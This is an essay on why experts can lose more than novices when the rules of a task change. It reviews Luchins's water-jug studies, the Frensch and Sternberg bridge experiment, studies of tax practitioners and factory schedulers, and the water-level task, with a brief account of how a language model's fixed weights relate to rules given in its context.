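# Why experts can lose more than novices when the rules of a task change

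## What a rule change can do to skill, and how the harm is measured

Most research on expertise finds advantages. People with long practice in a domain remember more of it, solve its problems faster and make fewer mistakes. A smaller body of work, going back to experiments that the psychologist Abraham Luchins published in 1942, concerns how practice might also do harm. When the rules of a task change, habits that used to give good results can give bad ones, and the performance of people with the strongest habits may drop the most. In the best-known test, bridge experts had more trouble than novices adapting to a deep change in the rules of the game. Psychologists have argued ever since about how widely that result applies, and in the 2020s researchers began running similar tests on AI systems.

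Winston Churchill described one such failure of his own. On the night of 13 December 1931 he got out of a taxi in the middle of Fifth Avenue in New York, which then carried traffic both ways, and headed for the far pavement. In England, where cars keep to the left, a pedestrian halfway across a road has to look left. In *My New York Misadventure*, Churchill (1932) recalled that he "instinctively" looked left, saw headlights some 200 yards off and judged that he had time to cross. A car doing at least 30 miles an hour then hit him from the right. "Habit played me a deadly trick," he wrote. He had just spent most of an hour riding up and down the same avenue on the right-hand side, so ignorance of the American rule is unlikely to explain his mistake.

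Other travellers report the same lapse. In *Right-looking habit and maladaptation of pedestrians in areas with unfamiliar driving rules*, Ye, Wong and colleagues surveyed 581 pedestrians in Hong Kong, where traffic keeps left, including 342 from places where it keeps right. Foreign pedestrians tended to keep looking the way they did at home, especially if they had arrived recently, and those who did so had more trouble with the local traffic. The survey relied on self-reports and compared newcomers with other people who had stayed longer, so it cannot show how fast any one person adapts.

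Neither the accident nor the survey includes the most important comparison, which is with someone who had very little practice at crossing roads. In Churchill's place, that person might have looked both ways or might have walked out without looking. A habit can cause an accident without making its owner worse off than a beginner. So the questions are whether greater skill under the old rules brings greater harm under the new ones, whether the harm is ever large enough to make the expert do worse than the novice, and whether we should expect the same of AI systems that developers have trained for a single domain.

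### Surface changes and deep changes

In this literature, an expert is someone whose long practice in a domain has led to high performance. Researchers usually identify experts by a rating, a rank or years in a profession. A novice knows the rules and can take part but has little practice. Both terms are relative, so the novice in one study might count as fairly expert in another. Anderson's 1993 review, *Problem Solving and Learning*, describes most of this research as a comparison of relative experts with relative novices, and cites an estimate that mastery takes about ten years in most professions.

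The effect of a rule change depends as much on the kind of change as on the kind of person. In a simple card game, four players each lay down a card, the highest card of the suit that was led takes all four (a "trick"), and whoever takes the most tricks wins. Replacing hearts and spades with stars and moons and renaming the ace "the tower" would be a surface change, because every plan that worked before still works once the players have learned the new labels. Keeping the same cards but making the player with the fewest tricks the winner would be a deep change, because it alters which strategies work. The ace would go from being the best card to hold to being a liability, even though it looks the same.

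A deep rule change can be simple. New York's traffic rule just reverses England's, so cars drive on the right instead of the left. A deep change also leaves some of an expert's knowledge useful. A card player who is good at remembering which cards have been played can still use that skill when the aim is to avoid tricks. The later experiments are hard to interpret mostly because the same person has some knowledge that still helps and some that now hurts.

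### How practice turns facts into routines

One of the two main ways psychologists describe an expert's knowledge is as a schema, an organised body of knowledge about a domain that a person uses to interpret new cases. In a classic study that Anderson reviews, physics novices sorted problems by visible features, such as whether they included an inclined plane, while experts sorted them according to Newton's laws. Schemas like the experts' should protect against surface changes, because an expert who sorts by the underlying law relies little on what a problem looks like. They should protect less against deep changes, which alter the relations the expert sorts by.

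The other is proceduralised knowledge, which a person has practised until it runs as a fast routine with little deliberate control. Anderson's ACT* theory describes how it forms. A learner starts with facts and solves new problems by finding and adapting worked examples, often talking through the steps. With repetition, the steps become production rules, which pair a condition with an action. One of Anderson's examples, from geometry, is to conclude that two triangles are congruent if the three sides of one match the three sides of the other. He calls the change from facts to rules "knowledge compilation". The learner stops talking through the steps and no longer has to recall the example.

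Each rule also has a strength, which grows with use. The time a task takes, or the number of errors, falls with practice roughly as

P = A × N^(−b)

where N is the number of practice trials, A sets the scale and b is a constant, usually below one. If a first attempt takes 20 seconds and b is 0.5, the fourth takes 10 seconds and the sixteenth takes 5. Improvement never quite stops, but each further gain costs more practice than the last.

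Churchill's habit can be written as an if-then rule: if you are in the middle of a two-way road and want to reach the far side, then look left. The country is not part of the condition. Cars in London always drive on the same side, so a pedestrian who practices there has no reason to include the side in the rule. On Fifth Avenue the condition still matched, so Churchill still looked left, but looking left was no longer useful.

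Something similar may have happened on 10 January 2000, when a Crossair airliner crashed about two minutes after leaving Zurich, killing all ten people aboard. The instrument at issue, the artificial horizon, shows a pilot how far the aircraft is tilting. On the eastern type, a small aircraft symbol tilts against a fixed horizon; on the western type, the horizon tilts behind a fixed aircraft. In a bank to the right, the moving part leans right on the eastern type and left on the western. Doyle, reporting for FlightGlobal during the inquiry, noted a safety recommendation about pilots who first trained on the eastern type and could sometimes have difficulty with the western one. In its final report, the Swiss Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (2002) listed factors that may have contributed, including that the Moldovan captain fell back under stress on a reaction he had learned earlier.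 The same list includes the possible effects of medication, so the crash illustrates the problem but proves little. It does show that the distinction between surface and deep changes can blur, because the aircraft flew as it always had, but the new display reversed the relation between the picture and the right movement of the controls.

It is a short step from Anderson's account to the prediction that experts will suffer more. When several rules match the same situation, the chance that each one runs depends on its strength. Suppose, purely for illustration, that strength is the square root of the number of uses and that two competing rules run in proportion to their strengths. An expert who has used the old rule 10,000 times gives it a strength of 100. After 100 uses of the new rule its strength is 10, and the old rule still runs about 91% of the time. A novice who had used the old rule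 only 100 times would by then be running each of them half the time. The same amount of new practice leaves the expert with far more interference. (Real people can also stop and think, which this little model leaves out.)

There is an equally respectable argument for the opposite prediction. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, in *Inflexibility of Experts*, point out that, according to theories drawn from the study of chess players, practice not only strengthens old responses but also makes the conditions that trigger them more specific and adds alternative responses. A strong player notices small differences between positions that a weak player misses, and knows more than one way to respond to them. If the condition for a routine is exact enough, a changed situation will not match it and so will not trigger the routine by mistake. Theory alone does not settle which effect is stronger, but the answer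 probably depends on what the practice contained. Years of varied cases should teach a person to tell similar situations apart, while years of the same case give them no reason to learn this.

### Luchins's water jugs

Negative transfer is the harm that earlier learning does to performance on a new task, and Luchins's experiments are the standard demonstration. Participants had to measure out a given amount of water using three unmarked jugs of known capacity. They could solve every practice problem by filling the second jug, then pouring from it to fill the first jug once and the third jug twice. *Mind the Trap*, a later study of mindfulness and mental rigidity, includes a typical practice problem with jugs of 21, 127 and 3 units and a target of 100, which the method solves as 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100.

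Luchins then set a problem with two solutions. In the example from Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One*, the jugs hold 23, 49 and 3 units and the target is 20. The practised method still works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but so does filling the first jug and pouring off enough to fill the third (23 − 3 = 20). Anyone new to the problem is likely to see this shorter solution at once. After two such problems, Luchins set one on which the practised method failed. An example of this type from *Mind the Trap* has jugs of 14, 39 and 8 units and a target of 6. The practised method leaves 9 units in the jug, and only 14 − 8 gives the right amount.

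According to Bilalić and colleagues' summary of the results, after just five practice problems, over 80% of participants missed the shorter method and kept using the long one. The practice also made people worse at the problem that the long method could not solve, which 64% of them failed, compared with 5% of a control group that had skipped the practice problems.

Psychologists call the blocking of a better solution by a familiar one the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set. It is harder to notice than most negative transfer. A person who makes errors on a new task usually sees that something is wrong and corrects it, but on the two-solution problems the old method still gives a correct answer, so nothing prompts a search for a better one. The next problem also called for a different method without any announcement or change in the rules of pouring. Abraham and Edith Luchins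 later tried various ways to prevent or weaken the effect, mostly without success. Their 1950 abstract describes a state in which "instead of the individual mastering the habit, the habit masters the individual". Psychology Software Tools reproduces the abstract beside its computer version of the task.

That is too harsh for at least some of the evidence. People who miss the short method make only a couple of extra pours, and someone with a working method and a row of problems to get through has reason not to look for another. Binz and Schulz (2021) argue that keeping to the longer method can be a sensible way to save effort. This defence is less convincing when the old method gives a wrong answer and people still cannot find a two-step subtraction.

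Luchins thought that the number of practice problems beyond the first made no difference to the harm, but he published no systematic evidence. In *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, Crooks and McNeil (2009) randomly assigned 81 students to solve between 0 and 40 practice problems before the test.

| Practice problems | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
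| Used the short method on both of the first two-solution problems | 76% | 22% | 27% | 0% | 12% | 7% |
| Solved the problem that the old method could not solve | 95% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 43% |

A single practice problem was enough to hide the short method from most people, but outright failure took much longer to appear. After five practice problems nobody failed, whereas 64% had failed in Luchins's study. His famous figure is therefore a poor guide to how much practice it takes to do real damage. Most of Crooks and McNeil's groups had only about a dozen students, so any single percentage is shaky, but the overall decline with practice was large and nearly linear.

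Unlike studies of real experts, they assigned the amount of practice at random, so the difference cannot be due to the sort of person who chooses to practise. But solving forty jug problems does not make someone an expert. Bilalić and colleagues make a similar point about Luchins's participants, saying that people who have solved a few introductory problems can hardly be called experts. Such participants have practised one method but lack the stock of alternatives that a chess master or an accountant has built up, and that stock might be what protects an expert.

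### How to count a loss

To test whether real experts lose more than novices, a researcher has to choose how to measure the loss, and that choice can reverse the answer. Suppose an expert and a novice take a multiple-choice test, then take it again after the rules change. Pure guessing scores 25 points out of 100.

| | Expert | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Score before the change | 80 | 40 |
| Score after the change | 50 | 32 |
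| Absolute loss | 30 points | 8 points |
| Proportional loss | 37.5% | 20% |
| Share of the score above chance that remains | 25/55, or 45% | 7/15, or 47% |

The absolute loss is the score before the change minus the score after it. By that measure, the expert lost nearly four times as much as the novice. The proportional loss is the absolute loss divided by the starting score, and by that measure the expert lost less than twice as much. But a person who knew nothing would score 25 on this test, so the first 25 points don't reflect skill. Without those points, the expert started with 55 and kept 25, while the novice started with 15 and kept 7. Each kept just under half, which leaves almost no difference to explain. The expert still scores 18 points higher than the novice after the change.

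The right measure depends on the question. A manager choosing whom to put on the job right after a rule change needs only the scores after the change, and should pick the expert. A psychologist who wants to know whether expertise makes people rigid needs a different measure, because a large absolute loss can occur without any rigidity. If a change made half of everyone's skill worthless, the expert would lose 27.5 points and the novice 7.5, because the expert had more to lose.

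Another reason for the novice's small loss is that a novice who starts at 40 can fall only 15 points before reaching the level of guessing. The novice could lose 30 points, as the expert did, only if the new rules made the novice do worse than chance. Researchers call this a floor effect. If a change left everyone guessing, the expert would lose 55 points and the novice 15, and a careless reader might conclude that experts are fragile. Correcting for chance helps, but it makes the novice's result more sensitive to luck. One point more or less in the novice's second score changes the share of the above-chance score that remains by almost 7 percentage points, against less than 2 for the expert, so a few lucky guesses can make a novice look adaptable.

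A reversal, in which the expert falls behind the novice, is much harder to explain away. Suppose the expert had dropped to 28 while the novice still scored 32. The expert would have lost 52 points and kept only 3 of the original 55 above chance. Useful knowledge that fades equally for both cannot produce this result. If each keeps a share f of their score above chance, the expert ends at 25 + 55f and the novice at 25 + 15f, so the expert never scores lower. For a reversal, the expert's share must fall below 15/55, or about 27%, of the novice's. Something must therefore affect the expert in particular, and negative transfer is the natural candidate. Luchins's 64% against 5% is a reversal on a single problem. Much of the later evidence is weaker, showing experts who lose more points but stay ahead.

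The timing of the second test also affects the measured loss. Old routines are strongest in the first minutes under the new rules. Performance may then recover quickly or slowly with practice under those rules, and experts who lose more at first may also recover faster. If a study ends early, researchers cannot determine whether the loss is temporary or lasting.

The same measures apply to a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Developers first pretrain the model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it is good at predicting the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. They then train it further, for instance on example answers, on people's ratings of its replies, or on tasks such as programming where a computer can check the result. If most of that training concerns one domain, the result is a specialised model. The weights normally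 stay fixed once the model is in use, so a user who wants it to play chess by a new rule has to put the rule into the context, the text that the model processes with each request, including earlier messages and any documents the user supplies. The model may apply the new rule correctly while the rule stays in the context, but the weights still reflect the many games played under the old rule, and a new conversation starts from those same weights without the new rule.

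## The bridge experiment, 1989 to 1992

The psychologists Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg used the card game bridge to study how a rule change affects people with years of skill, rather than a few minutes' practice with water jugs. Experts and novices played against a computer under the ordinary rules and under altered ones, and Frensch and Sternberg compared how much each alteration hurt the two groups. They first wrote about the experiment in 1989, gave a further account in 1991, and returned to the theme in *On Being an Expert* (1992), a chapter on the advantages and disadvantages of expertise. Later writers cite all three dates for essentially one finding, though they do not always describe it the same way.

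### Bids, tricks and the lead

Four people play bridge, in two partnerships, with thirteen cards each. They begin with an auction, in which each bid stands for a number of tricks and names either a trump suit, whose cards beat those of every other suit, or "no trumps". Each new bid must outrank the one before. The last bid becomes the contract, a promise by one partnership to take at least that many tricks. Partners may not tell each other what they hold, so they also use their bids as a code.

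The play resembles the simple trick game from the previous section, except that players must follow the suit that was led if they can, and anyone who has run out of it may win the trick with a trump. Whoever wins a trick leads to the next one, and beginners tend to overlook how much this matters. The leader chooses the suit, so a player with the only remaining clubs can win trick after trick with them, even with a five or a seven, if nobody has a trump left and the player can get the lead.

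Experts rely heavily on these rules. They use the bids and each card played to infer who probably holds the missing cards, and they plan several tricks ahead based on who will have the lead. Novices do much less of this.

### Experts lost more but stayed ahead

Sternberg summarised the results in *The Nature of Creativity* (2006). Experts played better than novices under the ordinary rules. A surface change slightly worsened both groups' play, and both quickly recovered. A deep change hurt the experts more than the novices at first, but the experts later recovered.

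Bilalić and colleagues, citing the accounts of 1989 and 1991, add that novices had more trouble than experts with the perceptual changes, meaning changes to how the game looked. They also report that the experts still outperformed the novices in the modified game, despite their greater loss. The experts may have fallen behind for the first few hands, but neither summary gives results hand by hand.

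The surface changes did not hurt the experts more than the novices, so the experts' extra losses after the deep change seem to have come from the change in strategy. If Frensch and Sternberg had tested only a deep change, the result could also have meant that experts play fast, expect the game to look a certain way and fumble whenever anything is odd.

Sternberg gives no scores in his summary, so it is hard to say how much more the experts lost, and impossible to work out what proportion of their skill they lost. He also does not say how many people played, how he and Frensch decided who was an expert, or how many hands the recovery took. The made-up test scores from the previous section fit his description, and in that example the expert and the novice kept nearly the same share of their skill. His summary is therefore good evidence that experts lost more than novices, but much weaker evidence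 that they lost a larger share of their skill.

### Which rule changed?

Accounts of the deep change differ. Sternberg does not say in his summary which rule changed. The psychologist Jennifer Wiley (1998), in *Expertise as mental set*, writes that the new version of the game "changed the bidding procedure". Other accounts describe a change in who leads to the next trick. Both may be right, because Frensch and Sternberg seem to have made more than one deep change. Bilalić and colleagues use the plural, and the philosopher Daniel Kilov (2020), in *The brittleness of expertise and why it matters*, refers to "various arbitrary rule changes".

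The disagreement matters because a new lead rule and a new bidding rule could hurt an expert for quite different reasons.

The following hand, which is not from the experiment, illustrates what a new lead rule could do. There are no trumps and three tricks remain. South leads, followed by West, North (South's partner) and East.

| Player | Cards left |
|---|---|
| South | Ace of spades, 7 and 5 of clubs |
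| West | 9 of spades, jack and 8 of hearts |
| North | 4 of spades, 6 and 3 of hearts |
| East | 2 of spades, king and queen of diamonds |

Under the ordinary rule, South can lead the ace of spades. West plays the 9, North the 4 and East the 2, and the ace wins. South therefore leads again and plays the two clubs, which both win because nobody else has a club. South takes all three tricks, and would also have done so by playing the clubs first and the ace last.

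Now suppose the highest card still takes the trick, but the next lead goes to whoever played the lowest card of the suit that was led. South's ace wins as before, but East played the 2, so East leads the king of diamonds next. No one else has a diamond, so the king is both the highest and the lowest card of its suit, and East takes the trick and keeps the lead. East's queen wins the last trick in the same way, and South has had to throw away both clubs.

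| South's plan | Tricks under the ordinary rule | Tricks under the altered rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ace first, then the clubs | 3 | 1 |
| Clubs first, then the ace | 3 | 3 |

A good player knows that the order doesn't matter here under the ordinary rule, so has no reason to think about it. Under the altered rule, the order makes a difference of two tricks. Much other planning would go wrong too. Winning a trick with a high card would no longer give a player the lead, and a 2, normally about the least useful card, could be the best way to get it. A novice who plays high cards without considering who will lead next has less planning to spoil, and an ace still takes its trick.

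A new bidding rule would disrupt play in a different way. At each level of the auction the suits rank, from the bottom, as clubs, diamonds, hearts and spades, with no trumps above them all. When one partner opens with a bid of one no trump, many pairs use a reply of two clubs to ask whether the opener has four hearts or four spades. The opener answers two hearts, two spades, or two diamonds for neither. This works because two clubs is the lowest bid at its level, so all three answers outrank it. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that an experimenter reversed the ranking of the suits. Two clubs would then outrank all three answers, and the opener could not legally give any of them.

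An expert pair would lose a useful tool that a novice who had never heard of the convention didn't have. This extra loss needn't involve stubbornness, because the experts could understand the new ranking perfectly, never bid out of habit, and still do worse than before because their code no longer worked. With the altered lead rule, by contrast, South had a winning plan available and could miss it by playing in the usual way.

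### Rebuilding a plan or fighting a habit

Sternberg suggests that the experts suffered more because they "make more and deeper use of the existing structure" of the game, and so had more to rethink when that structure changed. South's plan in the hand above, for example, depends on keeping the lead, so South would have to rebuild it under the new rule, while a player without a plan would have nothing to rebuild. Sternberg introduces this explanation with "presumably", and it is best read as a reasonable guess.

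Wiley suggests a rival explanation, that highly proceduralised knowledge may have made the experts less flexible. On this view, the experts struggled because of negative transfer from their old routines. Bilalić and colleagues mention the same idea, but signal their scepticism with the word "supposedly".

The two explanations predict different mistakes. If experts have to rebuild their plans, they should slow down and play more like novices for a while. If their old routines still run, they should make plays that would have been good under the old rules, and they could do worse than the novices. Sternberg describes only overall performance, which fits either one. A record of which cards the experts misplayed would help to separate the two explanations.

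The recovery gives some support to Sternberg's version. In the toy model from the previous section, the expert still followed the old rule most of the time after 100 uses of the new one. If skill were only a matter of habits competing by strength, experts should have struggled for much longer than an experiment lasts. But people who understand a new rule can stop and work out a new plan, and experts may be good at that. The strength of this argument depends on how fully and how quickly the experts recovered, and Sternberg's summary gives neither.

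Bridge skill might not explain all of the difference, because researchers can't randomly assign people to spend years playing bridge. If the experts were also older than the novices, for example, age might explain part of their slower start.

Sternberg uses the experiment to argue that knowledge can lead to "a closed and entrenched perspective" and so hinder creativity. The experiment is slightly odd evidence for this, because the experts had trouble with the new structure but got over it, and people stuck in one way of seeing things would not. The result fits a more modest claim, that a deep change in the rules sets experts back more than novices at the start.

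### The finding gets harsher in the retelling

When other people describe the experiment, the first thing they leave out is the experts' recovery. The organisational psychologist Adam Grant, in a passage that Quotewise reproduces, writes that expert bridge players struggled more than novices to adapt when the rules changed. This is accurate, but he goes straight on to conclude that as we gain knowledge we become "prisoners of our prototypes", without mentioning that the experts recovered before the experiment ended.

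Retellings often leave out the difference between surface and deep changes too. Kilov writes that experts generally suffered more than novices from "any rule change". This is defensible if renaming the suits does not count as a rule change, but it omits the comparison that makes the experiment informative. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026), a paper about artificial general intelligence, reports the finding as "the more expert the player, the harder it was to adapt". That describes a steady trend, with the best players suffering most. But Sternberg describes two groups, and a difference between two groups cannot show whether the strongest experts had more or less trouble than the weaker ones.

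The experts outperformed the novices even in the modified game. Wiley nevertheless places the experiment under the heading "When Nonexperts Outperform Experts", among studies in which a new task conflicts with practised behaviour. She is more careful when she describes the bridge experiment itself, writing only that experts had a harder time adapting.

*If Experts Converge on the Same Answer are they Less Creative* (2011) gives the broadest version of the claim. It cites Frensch and Sternberg, together with another work, for the idea that experts may be more prone than beginners to "set, functional fixedness, and confirmation bias". Set is the tendency to keep using a practised method, as in Luchins's jug problems, and the bridge result is at least relevant to it. Functional fixedness is the failure to see a new use for a familiar object, and confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence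 for what one already believes. A player could have trouble with a new lead rule without showing functional fixedness or confirmation bias.

### Is it still bridge?

Bilalić and colleagues have a more basic objection, which is that changing the rules of a game creates a new game in which bridge experts are not experts. We wouldn't call a tennis champion inflexible for playing badminton badly the first time. If the altered game differs from bridge as badminton differs from tennis, then Frensch and Sternberg found that experts have difficulty outside their field, which is neither surprising nor a fault in their expertise.

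Kilov accepts part of this. He defines a domain of expertise roughly as the set of situations a person can reach by following the rules of the activity, so if the rules change enough, people can stop being experts without losing any of their abilities. But he adds that not every rule change makes a new domain, since the rules of chess have changed over time. The game stops being bridge somewhere between renaming the suits and replacing it with poker, and it is not obvious that a new rule about bidding or leading goes that far.

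The experts played better than the novices, which also counts against the idea that the game was entirely new. If bridge skill were irrelevant to it, the two groups should have played about equally well, apart from any difference in general ability. Much of what the experts knew, presumably including how to remember the cards and infer who held the rest, was still useful.

A defender of the experiment can grant that the altered bridge was a new game. The experiment then measures how skill at bridge transfers to a close relative of bridge, which is the right thing to measure if we want to know how a rule change affects skilled people. Churchill was not an expert at crossing American roads either, but he still brought his English habit with him. Kellogg Insight's *New game, old moves* describes similar behavior in research by Salant and Spenkuch, who found that first-time players of a chess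 variant with a scrambled back row still drew heavily on opening moves they remembered.

This reply seems right to me about the basic finding, but it would be stronger with one more group of players.

The novices in the experiment already knew ordinary bridge, so they too had something to unlearn. To measure negative transfer properly, a researcher would also need people who had learned only the altered game and had practiced it as much as the experts and novices had.

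The objection does succeed against the wider conclusion, which people often draw, that experts are generally inflexible. Bilalić and colleagues accept that experiments like this one show that experience can lead to inflexibility, but they deny that such experiments justify the general claim, and the bridge results give no reason to disagree. An expert who struggles with a new lead rule may still be better than any novice at finding an unusual play in an ordinary hand. Kilov makes the compatible point that experts in some fields may cope well with new situations under the old rules but fail when the rules change slightly, while experts in other fields may do the opposite. A researcher who wants to test how experts handle unusual problems within their own field has to keep the rules the same.

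The "new game" objection is also weaker outside games, in work where rule changes are a normal part of the job. Tax advisers deal with amended laws throughout their careers, and their profession remains the same when a legislature abolishes a deduction, whereas a bridge player can play for a lifetime without a change to the rule for who leads to the next trick.

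## Tax practitioners and other early tests, 1989 to 1998

In *Analogical transfer and expertise in legal reasoning*, Marchant, Robinson and colleagues (1991) gave tax practitioners extra help in learning from earlier cases, and the practitioners then learned less from them. Writers often cite a study of tax practitioners alongside Frensch and Sternberg's bridge experiment as a second example of the same effect. They usually describe it incorrectly, as showing that experienced accountants did worse than students at applying a new tax law.

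### Learning from a decided case

Lawyers and tax advisers often solve a new problem by finding a similar old case and applying its reasoning, a method psychologists call analogical transfer. This is difficult because how alike two cases look is not a reliable guide to whether the same point decides both.

In an invented example, a salesman who flies himself to meet customers takes flying lessons and deducts the cost as a business expense. A court refuses the deduction because the lessons, though useful in his present job, also qualify him for a new one as a commercial pilot. A social worker then asks whether she can deduct the cost of a law degree that she uses in her work every day. Her question does not involve aircraft, but her degree, like his lessons, also qualifies her for a new job. Anyone who applies the court's reasoning will tell her that she cannot deduct the cost.

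An experienced adviser might get this wrong by following a well-practised rule that a student wouldn't have. After approving training costs for hundreds of clients, the adviser is used to deducting any training that is useful in the client's present job. The law degree fits that rule, so the adviser may say yes before taking the salesman's case into account.

### Extra help that backfired

The novices in the three experiments were students on introductory tax courses, and the experts were experienced practitioners from multinational accounting firms. In the first experiment, Marchant and colleagues had everyone read a decided case and then work on a tax problem. The case was analogous to the problem for only some of the participants. Reading an analogous case made only a small difference, which was about the same for practitioners and students.

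In the other two experiments, the researchers tried to increase the transfer. They had participants think about the case in the way the later problem would require, and gave them several analogous cases instead of one, which should make the shared principle easier to spot. This help increased transfer among the students but reduced it among the practitioners.

Marchant and colleagues had not expected this, so they went back to the practitioners' answers. The less experienced practitioners had responded to the help as predicted, but the more experienced ones had not. Their explanation is that the more experienced practitioners had a highly proceduralised rule for this kind of problem, and that the extra help brought it to mind. In the invented example, an adviser who studies the salesman's case closely also spends longer thinking about deductions for training, so the old rule comes to mind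 more readily when the social worker asks her question. A student has no such rule and can draw only on the case itself.

The tax result fits negative transfer better than the bridge result does. The bridge experts may have had more plans to rebuild, but the practitioners faced no new structure that required rebuilding. The split within the expert group also suggests that the harm grew with experience.

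The explanation came after the results, though, from dividing a group that Marchant and colleagues had first treated as one. Researchers who look for a pattern after a surprising result can usually find one. The practitioners may also have had good reason to doubt that one decision settled a new problem, since people who know the law well might notice more differences the more closely they study it. A student on an introductory course has little to go on besides the decision itself.

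### Was there a new tax law?

The retelling probably comes partly from Wiley, who writes that expert accountants were less likely than novices to apply correctly "new information they had just read about a tax law". The law disqualified certain standard business deductions. In this wording, the information was new to the people reading it, but the law could have been decades old. It is easy to shorten the phrase to "a new tax law", which makes the study seem to be about legislators changing the rules on people who had learned the old ones.

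Marchant and colleagues had participants apply the reasoning of a decided case to another problem. In their summary, they do not describe accountants who keep applying a repealed law. That is a different mistake from missing the point of an old case, and it would need a different remedy.

They also did not test people before and after a change, so their results cannot be used to calculate an absolute or proportional loss. The benefit that practitioners got from a relevant case fell, but they could still have been better than students at most tax problems. Wiley's description implies that the experts did worse than the novices on the particular problems in the study, but a drop for one group and a rise for the other are not enough to establish that.

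The same team soon found conditions in which experts had no disadvantage. In *The Use of Analogy in Legal Argument*, Marchant, Robinson and colleagues (1993) asked 63 graduate students and 38 experienced professionals to analyse three tax cases and then resolve a problem. The control group's cases were all unrelated to the problem. The other group received one unrelated case, one that resembled the problem only on the surface and one that shared only its structure. For the social worker, the surface match might be another dispute that involved a law degree but was decided by a missing receipt.

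In the 1993 experiment, both students and professionals relied heavily on the case with the same structure and hardly used the one that only looked similar. The professionals had several cases to analyse, much as some had in 1991, but this time it did them no obvious harm. The earlier explanation fits this result if the new problem did not trigger a well-practised rule that conflicted with the useful case. The experiment did not vary whether such a rule existed, so it does not test that idea. The students were also probably more advanced than the 1991 beginners, which would make the two comparisons less alike than they look.

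In a second study in the same article, 128 professionals and 146 students each read four cases, and Marchant and colleagues varied who had won. People relied more on the structurally similar case when its outcome matched the one they predicted for the new problem. The outcome also affected their use of the case that was only superficially similar. Marchant and colleagues conclude that practical aims can override similarity in a field where people argue for one side. This makes the flattering explanation of the 1991 result more plausible. Tax advisers who set aside an inconvenient case may be doing their job, even though a psychologist who scores only transfer would record a failure.

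### Factory schedulers on a simplified board

The closest thing to a rule change in these early studies arose because researchers wanted to move a factory job into a room with a video camera. Huguenard, Prietula and Lerch (1989), in *PERFORMANCE =/= BEHAVIOR*, studied reactive scheduling, which means repairing a production plan after something unexpected happens. Of their three professional schedulers, one had 20 years' experience, and the other two had six to eight years' and had also supervised schedulers for a long time. The six novices were undergraduates who had never done the job.

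The plan covered two weeks of work on three machines, and magnetic cards on a metal board represented the jobs. A good repair broke none of the physical constraints, such as which machine could run which job. It also put urgent jobs first and avoided "setups", the pauses needed to change a machine's equipment. After a tutorial and two practice problems, each person worked through six problems while thinking aloud. Huguenard and colleagues did not analyze the last two problems because people were getting tired.

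In the first problem, a machine had to shut down for eight hours in the middle of a job. The best repair was to push the later jobs back and finish the interrupted job as soon as the machine restarted, because it still had the right equipment in place. As one would expect of experts, all three did this straight away, taking about one minute on average. The novices took 3.6 minutes on average, and only two of them found the same repair.

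But the board differed from the factory in several small ways. A real scheduler could change the length of a production run, whereas the cards had a fixed length. The experts didn't have their usual list of jobs, sorted by stock level and compatibility. One job could appear as two separate cards, unlike in the factory. Huguenard and colleagues had also dropped a restriction on when one type of job could run, to make the task easier. Fixing the length of a run is a deep change because it rules out a strategy that used to work, while showing one job on two cards is a surface change.

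The second problem, in which late materials forced a job to wait, exposed these differences. All three experts started with the same efficient plan and carried it out within three minutes, but then got stuck on the conflicts that remained. The scheduler with 20 years' experience had the most trouble. He kept proposing to change the length of a run, although he knew that the cards did not allow it, and he treated two cards for one job as two different products. He also kept worrying about factory matters that had no place on the board. He said he had to push such things aside, "and it's not easy".

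A record like that would have helped with the bridge experiment. The scheduler was slow while he worked out a new plan, but he also made mistakes that came from particular pieces of the old job, and he could hear himself making some of them. Huguenard and colleagues argue from this that when a task changes, specific parts of expertise fail rather than all of it, and the expert still plans like an expert.

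The numbers are much less convincing than the recordings. Huguenard and colleagues write that simple modifications degraded the experts' performance, "sometimes to the level of the novices". But they did not test the same people on the unmodified task, so they inferred the fall instead of measuring it. The claim that the groups were level rests mostly on the lack of a statistically significant difference, and with nine people few differences would be significant. On the third problem, the novices took over four times as long as the experts on average, and even that difference was not significant. On the second problem, two of the three experts produced a workable schedule, compared with two of the six novices.

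Huguenard and colleagues analysed four problems, and the experts were slower than the novices only on the fourth, averaging 6.1 minutes against 4.5. Two of the three experts finished in 2.35 and 3.70 minutes, so the third must have taken about 12. He was again the man with 20 years' experience, and without him the experts would have averaged about three minutes, faster than the novices. Perhaps his extra years of scheduling had made his routines harder to put aside, or perhaps he just misread the cards that day. Three experts are enough to show how old routines can get in the way, but too few to show how often they do or whether more experience makes it worse.

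The paper was partly a warning to people who build expert systems, computer programs designed around a specialist's knowledge. They often watched an expert work on a simplified version of the job. Huguenard and colleagues point out that the simplification itself may make the expert perform badly, in which case the builders would copy the wrong thing.

### Waitresses, bartenders and the tilted glass

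If you tilt a glass of water and hold it still, the surface of the water stays horizontal. Many adults who are asked to draw it slope the line in the direction of the tilt. Hecht and Proffitt (1995), in *The Price of Expertise*, predicted that people who carry drinks for a living would be especially likely to make this mistake. A waitress carrying a full mug watches the gap between the beer and the rim, because that gap determines whether she spills any. Hecht and Proffitt thought this habit would make her judge the water's surface relative to the glass instead of the ground, and so draw it at a slant.

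They tested 120 people in Munich, 20 in each of six groups: waitresses, bartenders, housewives, bus drivers, male graduate students and female graduate students. The waitresses and bartenders had at least five years' experience, and the waitresses worked at Oktoberfest, where they carried up to five one-litre mugs in each hand. Everyone drew the water's surface in a picture of a beaker tilted by 50 degrees, and a line within 5 degrees of horizontal counted as correct.

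Of the waitresses and bartenders, 32.5% drew a correct line, compared with 52.5% of the housewives and bus drivers. Waitresses with longer service tended to make larger errors (a correlation of 0.41). Hecht and Proffitt took this as evidence against the idea that serving work just attracts people who are bad at the task. They believed this was the only documented case of performance getting worse with experience.

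Nearly all of that 20-point gap came from the men. Eight of the 20 bartenders were correct, compared with 15 of the 20 bus drivers. Among the women, five of the 20 waitresses and six of the 20 housewives were correct.

Two years later, Vasta, Rosenberg and colleagues (1997), in *Experience and the Water-Level Task Revisited*, tried to repeat the experiment in North America and got the opposite result. They matched bartenders, waiters and waitresses more closely with salespeople and clerical workers of the same gender, age and education, and the servers were more accurate on two versions of the task. But the groups were about as small as the ones in Munich, so for almost thirty years there were two small studies that disagreed.

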